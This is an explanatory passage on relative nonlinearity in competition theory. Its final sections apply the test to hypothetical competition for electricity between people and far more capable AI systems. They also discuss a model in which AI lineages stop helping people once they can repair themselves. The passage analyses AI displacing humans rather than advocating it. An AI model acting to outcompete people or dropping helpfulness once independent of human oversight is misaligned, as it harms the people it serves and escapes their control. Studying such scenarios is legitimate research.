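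The tighter limit helps less when both predators saturate. For the pair with half-saturation constants of 10 and 41 and a carrying capacity of 120, the same constraints on the prey lower the highest death rate only from 0.646 to 0.636. Most of the shortfall here must come from the time real prey spend at intermediate levels.

### Comparing a measured gap with the ceiling

Researchers who have measured both growth curves can make the comparison in five steps:

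1. Calculate each species' R* for the place where the two compete. The species with the lower R* is the resident in the steps that follow, and the other is the invader.
2. Record the lowest and highest resource levels while the resident is established without the invader. A short record may miss rare peaks, so for a living resource it is safer to use the carrying capacity as the maximum and zero as the minimum. For a pulsed nutrient, the maximum is the level just after a pulse.
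3. Calculate the ceiling. Two saturating curves need only the formula above, or the alternation between the two recorded extremes if the minimum is well above zero. For curves of other shapes, subtract a positive multiple of the resident's curve from the invader's and note the largest difference within the range. The multiple that makes this largest difference smallest gives the highest average growth rate the invader could have.
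4. Compare the invader's death rate with the ceiling, and repeat the calculation for all the plausible values of the fitted parameters. If the death rate is above the ceiling for nearly all of them, relative nonlinearity can't explain the invader's survival, and the researchers should look for a difference in diet, a storage effect or another cause.
5. If the death rate is below the ceiling, average the invader's growth rate over the actual resource record. If the average is positive, do the same with the roles reversed, because the species with the lower R* could still lose if its rival also makes the resource swing widely.

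The formula can also be solved for the peak resource level an invader needs. With half-saturation constants of 10 and 41 and a resident death rate of 0.8, an invader with a death rate of 0.7 has an R* of about 96. It could survive only if the resource sometimes rose above 207 units, so a carrying capacity of 120 rules it out without a simulation. An invader with a death rate of 0.5 needs peaks above only about 42 units. Church and colleagues' species 2 has this death rate, but it can invade only once the prey cycle with a standard deviation of about 11.5. An invader that passes the fourth step therefore still has to pass the fifth.

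## Checking whether coexistence survives more species, evolution and chance

Two species that pass the test in a model can still fail to coexist in nature. Real communities usually contain more than two competitors, natural selection can change the competitors' growth curves, and a population that falls to a few individuals can die out by chance.

### Counting species from means, variances and covariances

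When fluctuations are small, a species' average growth rate depends only on the mean and variance of each resource and on how the resources vary together. A species that persists must have an average growth rate of zero, which gives one equation per species. A single resource has only a mean and a variance, so the equations for two species determine both, and a third species could have an average growth rate of zero only by coincidence.

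Suppose three species have the average growth rates below, where D reflects the resource's mean and V its variance, as in the two-species formula.

- Species 1: 0.01D − 0.0001V
- Species 2: 0.01D − 0.02
- Species 3: 0.01D + 0.0001V − 0.05

Species 1 and 2 both break even only if D is 2 and V is 200. Species 3 then declines at a rate of 0.01. If its last term were −0.03, it would grow at 0.01, and at least one of the three species would eventually disappear.

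With several resources, the covariances count too. A covariance measures whether two resources tend to rise and fall together.

| Resources | Means | Variances | Covariances | Most species that can coexist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

For L resources, the means can support L species, and fluctuations over time can add up to L(L + 1)/2 more.

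Johnson and Hastings give two conflicting formulas for the number of species that relative nonlinearity can support on L resources. Their table gives L(L − 1)/2 for variation over time, which is zero for a single resource. Their text gives L(L + 1), half of which comes from variation over time and half from variation between places. The formula in the text is the right one, because L(L + 1)/2 gives one extra species on a single resource, as Chesson found and as every two-predator example requires. The formula in the table equals the number of covariances alone, so it appears to leave out the variances.

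Johnson and Hastings add that it is unclear how to build a model that reaches the maximum. They suspect that other limits matter more in practice, such as how far an organism's body can specialize.

### Why one prey species can support many predators

The limit of two species per resource doesn't hold for large fluctuations. Zicarelli proved in 1975 that any number of species can coexist stably on one living resource. Armstrong and McGehee describe this result as an extension of their own proof for two predators.

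The two results are compatible because the mean and variance do not fully describe how a resource fluctuates. The resource that alternated between 10 and 70 units in an earlier example has a mean of 40 and a variance of 900. A resource with long lean periods and brief peaks, spending 80% of its time at 25 units and 20% at 100, has the same mean and variance. But the saturating species from the earlier example averages 0.69 births on the first resource and 0.75 on the second, while the straight-line species does equally well on both. Species can therefore respond differently to a third quantity, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, and more complicated patterns provide others.

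Armstrong and McGehee found that many species can also coexist on a few nonliving resources. They started with three species that compete for three resources and whose numbers keep fluctuating, then added a larger group that competes for a fourth. The fluctuations let the species in the larger group coexist, so any number of species can persist on four resources. One nonliving resource supports only one species, and how many two or three can support was still unsolved when they wrote in 1980.

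These proofs show that such communities are possible, but a third competitor can easily stop a particular pair from coexisting. In Armstrong and McGehee's example, the linear opportunist needs a mean prey level of about 111. If a second linear predator with an R* of 105 arrived and persisted, the mean would be 105, which is too low for the first. Researchers therefore have to calculate each species' invasion growth rate with all its competitors established together, not just one at a time.

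The best-known example with many species is a plankton model that Huisman and Weissing published in 1999. In it, the species' numbers fluctuated chaotically, and more species than resources persisted. According to Hartig, Münkemüller and colleagues (2014), in *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity*, this result led to the conclusion that the paradox of the plankton was "essentially solved".

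A common objection is that such communities need finely chosen parameter values. It applies to Zicarelli's result too, since proving that some set of species can coexist doesn't show that a typical set would. To test the objection for a particular community, researchers can draw each species' parameters at random from their measured ranges and count how often all the species persist. If at least one species dies out in nearly every draw, fluctuations are a poor explanation for that community's diversity.

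A 2008 study by Shoresh, Hegreness and Kishony, cited by Hartig and colleagues, found that much of the diversity in such a model can also collapse when the species' use of resources evolves.

### Whether coexistence survives evolution

Hartig and colleagues tested whether relative nonlinearity itself survives evolution. In their main model, individuals live for one generation and leave an average of

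4.75/[1 + 4(N/K)^b]

offspring each, where N is the total population of both species and K is the carrying capacity. The resource is scarce when N is high. The exponent b is the trait that evolves, and it sets how strongly reproduction responds to crowding. When N is half of K, individuals with b = 0.9 leave 1.5 offspring and those with b = 5.4 leave 4.3. When N is one and a half times K, they leave 0.70 and 0.13.

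A population with b above about 2.5 fluctuates, overshooting the carrying capacity and then crashing. These fluctuations favor a competitor with a low b, which loses less in the crashes. When the low-b species is common, the population stays steady just below the carrying capacity, which favors a high b. Both requirements for relative nonlinearity are therefore met, and in many pairs of strategies, each can invade the other. In simulations with a carrying capacity of 200 individuals, some pairs of very different species lasted up to 10,000 times as long as pairs of identical species.

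Hartig and colleagues then let b mutate. They started with two species, with b values of 0.9 and 5.4, that coexisted for 300,000 generations without mutation. With mutation, both values soon moved out of the range that allows coexistence. One species died out, and the other evolved to an intermediate b close to the value at which fluctuations begin. They also varied reproductive rate and mortality, and evolution led to a single strategy at every combination that let the population survive.

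The equation shows why an intermediate strategy can displace both extremes. If the total population alternates between 67% and 127% of K, species with b = 0.9 and b = 5.4 both exactly replace themselves over two generations. A rare mutant with b = 2.5 increases by about 11% over the same period, because it grows faster than the b = 0.9 species when the resource is plentiful and declines less than the b = 5.4 species when the resource is scarce.

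Hartig and colleagues could make a single population evolve into two coexisting strategies, but only by altering the equation to put intermediate strategies at a disadvantage. They had to tune the alteration carefully, and the right values depended on the species' reproductive rate and mortality. They could think of no natural process that would produce such an alteration across many environments.

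They concluded that relative nonlinearity is unlikely to arise or last among species that evolve together, which might partly explain why ecologists have found so few examples. They thought it equally likely that the mechanism is just hard to detect. Species that evolved in separate places could still coexist through relative nonlinearity for a time after they meet. The model has separate generations and a constant resource supply, so the result doesn't directly apply to predators whose prey regrow gradually.

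### Predators that evolve their handling time

Research on the evolution of handling time covers that missing case. A predator that spends longer on each prey item catches fewer but can extract more food from each. Kisdi and Liu (2006) assumed smoothly diminishing returns from longer handling. Two predators with different handling times could coexist on cycling prey, but evolution always brought both to the same handling time, which ended their coexistence.

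Geritz, Kisdi and Yan (2007), in *Evolutionary branching and long-term coexistence of cycling predators*, found that this depends on the assumed trade-off. They constructed one in which the food gained per prey item rises in two steps with handling time. An insect predator might face this trade-off if it could quickly eat the flight muscles in its prey's thorax but needed more time to open the abdomen and get more food. "Lazy" predators that eat only the thorax do better when prey are abundant, and "diligent" ones that eat both parts do better when prey are scarce.

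In their example, the lazy predator has a handling time of 1.5, produces 0.9 offspring per prey item and has an R* of 0.133. The diligent predator has a handling time of 4.5, produces 1.5 offspring per prey item and has an R* of 0.095. R* is given as a fraction of the prey's carrying capacity, and the other values are in the model's own units. The pair is stable against mutants with any other handling time. But a single predator species evolves to one of two other end points instead of splitting in two, so the pair can form only if two sufficiently different predators are present from the start or one arrives from elsewhere.

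Geritz and colleagues found that a single predator species can split into two under some trade-offs, but usually only if the trade-off curve falls within a narrow range of shapes. Stable coexistence was easier to obtain between predators that already differed. The analysis covered only changes in handling time, so evolution of the predators' capture or death rates could still end their coexistence.

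Researchers can check whether an intermediate mutant could invade a measured pair by comparing its growth curve with a weighted average of the two residents' curves. This extends the rule for excluding an invader, which uses a multiple of one resident's curve. A mutant will invade if its curve lies above such an average at every resource level that occurs, and die out if its curve lies below it at all those levels. In the predator example, a mutant with a handling time of 3 can't invade if it produces fewer than about 1.18 offspring per prey item. If the mutant's curve crosses the average, researchers have to calculate its growth over the resource record with both residents present.

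Evolution can also end coexistence that doesn't depend on fluctuations. Mougi and Nishimura (2006), in *Evolution of the maturation rate collapses competitive coexistence*, modeled two competitors at steady densities. Individuals that matured sooner had fewer offspring. When the weaker competitor started with a slow maturation rate and the stronger one with a fast rate, selection could change the weaker one's rate so much faster than the stronger one's that the weaker one's adult population grew explosively and the stronger competitor went extinct. This isn't a case of relative nonlinearity, but it shows that a trait unrelated to the shared resource can determine which competitors persist.

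### Extinction at the low point of a cycle

The equations in most tests treat populations as continuous quantities, so a species can fall to a thousandth of an individual and recover. Geritz and colleagues note that for some handling times in their model, the cycles bring a population below 10⁻⁹, where the prey's carrying capacity is 1. If the carrying capacity were a million prey, a prey population that small would be less than a thousandth of an animal. Geritz and colleagues consider the model biologically meaningless at that point.

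Less extreme lows can also be dangerous. Suppose a species drops to five individuals once per cycle, and each then leaves a random number of offspring, averaging 0.7. If these numbers follow a Poisson distribution (the usual one for independent random events), the chance that none of the five leaves any offspring is e^(−3.5), or about 3%. Over 100 cycles, the chance of extinction from this cause alone is about 95%. In a habitat ten times as large, the low would be 50 individuals and the chance per cycle would be practically zero.

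The invasion growth rate can't measure this risk because it assumes an infinite population. Johnson and Hastings point out that, under this assumption, later good periods can always make up for a long bad one, whereas a real population may die out before they come. Armstrong and McGehee accepted that their equations could show only strong tendencies toward coexistence, since every finite population eventually dies out.

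Szilágyi and Meszéna (2010), in *Coexistence in a fluctuating environment by the effect of relative nonlinearity*, tested whether mutual invasibility predicts coexistence in a simple model with random environmental fluctuations. It correctly predicted long-term coexistence when species could become arbitrarily rare without going extinct. When they instead treated species as extinct below a threshold based on a realistic population size, coexistence was only short-term. They therefore question mutual invasibility as a test of coexistence when populations fluctuate widely.

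A larger population doesn't always last much longer. According to *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment* (2019), the time to extinction in a randomly varying environment increases as a power of population size, and the exponent depends on the growth rate when rare (the invasion growth rate). A population a million times as large is expected to last only about 15% longer if the exponent is 0.01, but a thousand times as long if it is 0.5. A barely positive invasion growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a species will last.

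### A simulation with finite populations

To check a pair for this risk, researchers can convert the model's densities into numbers of individuals in the actual habitat and make births and deaths random. Hartig and colleagues drew each individual's number of offspring from a Poisson distribution, with the mean given by the original equation. For predators and prey that reproduce continuously, the simulation can run in short time steps, with each individual having a small chance of reproducing or dying in each step. Prey births and deaths should be random too, because both predators starve if the prey die out. If the habitat receives immigrants, the simulation should include them at a realistic rate, because immigrants can restore a population after a crash.

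The researchers then start both species at their usual abundances and record how long it takes for one to disappear, over many runs. They compare this time with that for two identical species in the same habitat, which can also persist together for a long time before one dies out by chance. If the real pair lasts much longer than the identical pair, something is keeping both species present. If it lasts no longer, the mechanism is too weak to maintain coexistence at that population size, even if both invasion growth rates are positive. Repeating the runs with larger and smaller habitats shows how much space the pair needs.

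A second set of runs can test whether a rare species recovers. Hartig and colleagues added three individuals to an established population and checked whether any descendants remained after 500 generations. If the three lines die out independently, the cube root of the failure rate gives the chance that a single invader would fail. For example, if 51% of invasions by three individuals fail, about 80% of invasions by one would fail.

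These simulations ruled out some strategies that had passed the test in the equations. Species with very high values of b grew well when rare, but the fluctuations they caused soon drove the whole population to extinction.

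## Applying the test to humans and AI systems

Ecologists developed this test for species, but in principle it applies to any two populations that grow on the same fluctuating resource. Suppose people had to compete for electricity with far more capable AI systems. Could fluctuations in the supply keep the AI systems from displacing people?

No known study has measured this. The closest work is theoretical. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, compare human–AI competition for resources to a war of attrition, a game in which both sides accumulate losses until one gives up. They suggest this competition could lead to conventions for sharing resources, but the game doesn't describe how either side grows as the resource varies. There is some indirect evidence for electricity, because data centers and households already share grids.

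### What counts as growth

The natural unit for AI is computing capacity. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. AI's per capita growth rate is then the capacity added minus the capacity retired, per unit of existing capacity.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, reconstructed the power use of 155,410 AI chips from Alibaba's records. Power use rose by 39% in about six months, a growth rate of roughly 0.67 a year, while the human population grows by less than 0.01 a year. But Alibaba decided how many chips to install, so the chips' growth rate reflects the company's investment, and we can't infer AI's R* for electricity from it.

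Births minus deaths, the obvious measure for people, works poorly when the resource is electricity. Countries with plentiful electricity tend to have lower birth rates than countries with little, so human population growth may not rise with supply at all. A usable curve might have to leave out births and show only how many people die at each level of shortage.

Timing is another problem. Most power shortages last hours or days, but a large data center takes a year or more to build and a human generation takes decades. Only one competitor persisted in Burkart and colleagues' model when swings were that short, so short-term volatility could help humans and AI systems coexist only if each side's hour-to-hour power use directly changed the swings.

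### How each side responds to shortage and surplus

Much computing can be delayed. For *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran 96 AI chips in London for five days while grid specialists sent requests modeled on real events. The cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise request, and held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours while its most important jobs ran at nearly full speed. It also used more power when the grid's electricity was cleaner.

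An earlier trial, described in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), used 256 chips in Phoenix during two periods of peak demand. According to *To Defer or To Shift?* (2026), power use fell by 25% for three hours, and the service guarantees were still met.

These trials show what is technically possible, but they were small, and the London cluster ran training and batch jobs that could tolerate delays. Li's much larger sample had less room to cut power. Pausing all low-priority work would have reduced the facilities' power use by only about 6% on average. Operators could have counted on a cut of about 4.5% for one hour, or 3.5% for a full day, 95% of the time. They could cut more in an emergency by interrupting important training runs, but some jobs would have to restart or move elsewhere. Li estimated power use from records of chip activity because the data included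 no meter readings.

Idle chips are also expensive. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws one kilowatt, including cooling. The chip costs about 68 cents per hour over its life, while an hour of electricity might cost 10 cents. If the chip earns just enough to cover both, its owner would pay up to 78 cents per kilowatt-hour before switching it off, nearly eight times the normal price. Few households could pay that for long. How much people will pay for electricity depends on their income as well as their need, so an open market could send scarce power to chips even when people need it more.

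A data center also needs extra chips to use a surplus, because each chip can use only so much power. If the supply alternates between 30 and 90 megawatts, a data center with 60 megawatts' worth of chips uses 30 and then 60, an average of 45. With a steady supply of the same average, it would use 60. With 90 megawatts' worth of chips, it could use all the fluctuating supply, but a third of its capacity would sit idle on average.

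People can't pause when power runs short, and hospitals, water pumps and, in extreme weather, heating or cooling need a steady minimum of it. But stored food, water and fuel can carry people through a short outage, and hundreds of millions of people live without electricity today. In a city that depends on the grid for its water, many people could still die in a long blackout.

### Which side volatility would favor

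These facts support opposite conclusions. Volatility favors AI if computing can wait and people need a steady minimum, but it favors people if data centers must run constantly to pay for their chips and people can live off what they have stored.

| | Flexible computing, people who need steady power | Constant computing, people with stores |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility favors | AI | People |
| For both to persist, the lower R* must belong to | People | AI |
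| For both to persist, the supply must swing more when the common side is | People | AI |

AI far more capable than people would presumably have the lower R*, so it would outcompete them under a steady resource supply. Volatility could then save people only under the second reading, because under the first it would add to AI's advantage.

Which reading is right may depend on how long the swings last. Over hours, installed chips cap how much electricity AI can use, while stored supplies protect people from brief shortages. Over years, companies can keep turning extra electricity into more data centers, but a household that already has light, heat and refrigeration gains little protection from more power. AI's growth curve would then level off later than the human curve. If both curves saturate and AI has the lower R*, fluctuations could not prevent AI from excluding people, even if people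 decline more slowly when there is no power at all. Since population growth plays out over years, the first reading seems more likely to apply to medium- and long-term outcomes, though the evidence is thin.

Living without the grid protects people in a different way. People who get their food and heat from land and firewood depend on resources other than electricity, much as a species with a different diet from its competitor does. They could survive alongside AI even if the electricity supply were perfectly steady, as long as AI didn't also take the land.

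Even under the second reading, the ceiling limits how much volatility can help people. In an invented example, AI's growth rate is R/(R + 10) − 0.8 and the human rate is R/(R + 41) − 0.55, where R is the electricity supply and ranges from 0 to 120. The R* values are 40 for AI and 50 for people. The human R* is below its ceiling of 75, so the right fluctuations could let people persist.

If AI becomes twice as good at turning electricity into new capacity, its growth rate becomes 2R/(R + 10) − 0.8. Its R* falls to 6.7 and the ceiling falls to about 20, well below the human R* of 50, so no pattern of fluctuation within that range could save people. Volatility therefore protects people least when AI is far more capable, which is the case that matters most here.

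### Who makes the supply volatile

Data centers can suddenly disturb the grid. Howland reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) that 3.8 gigawatts of demand dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Savalia notes a similar event in 2024. When that much demand disappears within seconds, power plants briefly produce more electricity than customers use, which can destabilize the grid.

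In normal operation, though, AI's demand is steady. Power use in Li's sample varied by only about 6% within a typical day. The power use of different groups of chips did tend to rise and fall together, so the total fluctuated more than it would have if the groups had varied independently.

Households also cause swings, as when millions of people in Britain switch on appliances during breaks in popular television broadcasts. When Williams and colleagues replayed the surge from a football match, the London cluster reduced its power use as simulated household demand rose. This resembles the feedback in the first column of the table, where people cause swings and AI damps them. But the feedback in that column helps AI persist beside people who need less electricity, and doesn't help people whose R* is higher than AI's.

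The second reading requires the opposite pattern. The Virginia event is consistent with AI causing swings, but it was brief, and there is no evidence that such events slow AI's growth or that people make the supply steadier than AI does.

Regulators are also trying to remove this source of volatility. Texas approved rules in July 2026 that require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. A member of the regulator's staff wrote that reliability concerns increase with each new large computing site (quoted in DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). In November, PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation proposed their own requirements to federal regulators (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

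For households, a lasting shortage may matter more than these swings. According to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026), PJM expects data centers to add as much as 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038 and has said that states must protect retail customers from having costs shifted onto them. Federal regulators approved only part of PJM's plan to buy extra capacity, partly because of questions about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). Relative nonlinearity does not relieve this competition over the average supply and its price.

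Flexible computing could ease that competition by avoiding peak hours. *To Defer or To Shift?* cites an estimate that the US grid could serve more than 100 gigawatts of new demand without major expansion. The estimate uses a rough model of flexibility and leaves out limits on how much power transmission lines can carry.

### Where the comparison with species fails

The ecological test assumes that both competitors face the same resource level and that their growth curves determine which does better. These assumptions fail on a power grid if its rules give one competitor electricity while cutting off the other.

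In August 2026, PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to let it cut power to some new data centers before cutting power to households. *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the plan covered sites of 50 megawatts or more that had not secured their own supply by June 2027. PJM would have compensated them for the lost power. Under such a rule, a shortage would affect AI systems first, even if people were far more sensitive to outages.

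FERC rejected most of the plan in October, objecting that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) says this left the question largely to the states. Grid operators filed new proposals in November, some of them on flexible demand, according to Howland in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

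Data centers can also agree by contract to a lower priority for grid power. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes a service for data centers built beside power plants. Under this service, PJM could cut their grid power before cutting power to customers with guaranteed service.

The comparison also fails because of trade and ownership. A company that needs more electricity can build a power plant, and one that gives up electricity can receive payment. A gleaner can't add to the food supply or compensate its rival. Companies also own today's data centers, so the dispute over PJM's grid is among groups of people with different interests. But laws protect households only while people can enforce them, and AI that controlled power plants or wrote the rules could remove that protection.

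AI also still depends on people to make its chips, maintain its power plants and repair its equipment. In the models behind the test, a competitor benefits when its rival declines, but AI could decline too if it lost the people who maintain it.

### A different benefit of fluctuation

Lo and Zhao's model starts from this dependence. They consider lineages of AI systems, such as a model family whose copies share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. Humans can then help restore them, and may favor the ones that have been useful.

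In the model, helpful copies spend a fraction *c* of their resources on serving people, which leaves less for replication. The other copies put everything into replication. Each AI generation has a probability *p* of a shared failure. If humans restore only the helpful copies and the lineage can't restore itself, the share of helpful copies that gives the fastest long-run growth is *p*/*c*, up to 100%.

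With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, that share is 20%. Suppose each copy that puts everything into replication leaves 1.5 copies in a normal generation, and each copy that humans restore after a failure leaves one. A lineage with no helpful copies grows by 50% in every normal generation, but the first failure wipes it out. A lineage with 20% helpful copies grows by 47%, and a fifth of it survives the failure. Helping people therefore protects the lineage against failures, whether or not the AI intends it to.

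Growing autonomy removes this incentive. If the lineage can restore itself, the best share of helpful copies becomes

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (AI's restoration capacity / humans' restoration capacity).

When AI's repair capacity is a tenth of humans', the best share falls from 20% to about 10%. At about a fifth, it reaches zero. Helping people therefore stops being worthwhile before AI matches human repair capacity.

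The incentive can also disappear in other ways. If humans restore 85% of helpful copies but also 15% of the others, selection no longer favors helping at these values of *p* and *c*, even in a lineage that can't restore itself. If a growing AI population shares a limited amount of human help, each copy gets less. And once resources used for self-repair protect a lineage better than the same resources used to help people, selection favors only self-repair.

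People may not survive even if AI systems help them somewhat. Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which a larger human population could restore more AI copies. Two runs differed only in their random failures. People flourished in the run with five failures in the first human generation, but declined toward zero in the run with one. The additional failures had slowed AI's growth and given people time to increase. In 52% of 1,000 runs, people reached the favorable path within ten human generations. The model's key quantities are hard to estimate, and Lo and Zhao present its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

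This effect is different from relative nonlinearity, although both involve Jensen's inequality. Lo and Zhao's model doesn't need competitors whose curves bend differently. The relevant curve, the logarithm that turns numbers of copies into long-run growth, is the same for every lineage. Failures favor some AI lineages over others, and people benefit because they control the repairs. The effect would exist even if people and AI shared no resource. A power failure could be one of the shocks, but people would gain from AI's need for help afterward, not from coping better with scarce electricity.

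### When volatility could matter

Fluctuations in the electricity supply could protect people from a more capable AI competitor only if three conditions held. People would have to do better than AI at some supply levels that actually occur, the gap in R* would have to be below the ceiling, and AI would have to make the supply fluctuate more when AI was common than people did when people were common. People might meet the first condition during short outages. Nobody yet knows whether the gap in R* is below the ceiling, because no known study has measured the growth curves of people and AI.

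Even if people passed the test with a positive invasion growth rate, we still wouldn't know how many of them would survive or how well they would live.

Researchers could measure parts of the curves now by comparing how quickly companies add computing capacity in regions with reliable and unreliable power, and by measuring how human death rates change with the length of blackouts. But people own, finance and repair today's AI, and its growth curve could look very different if it no longer needed them.
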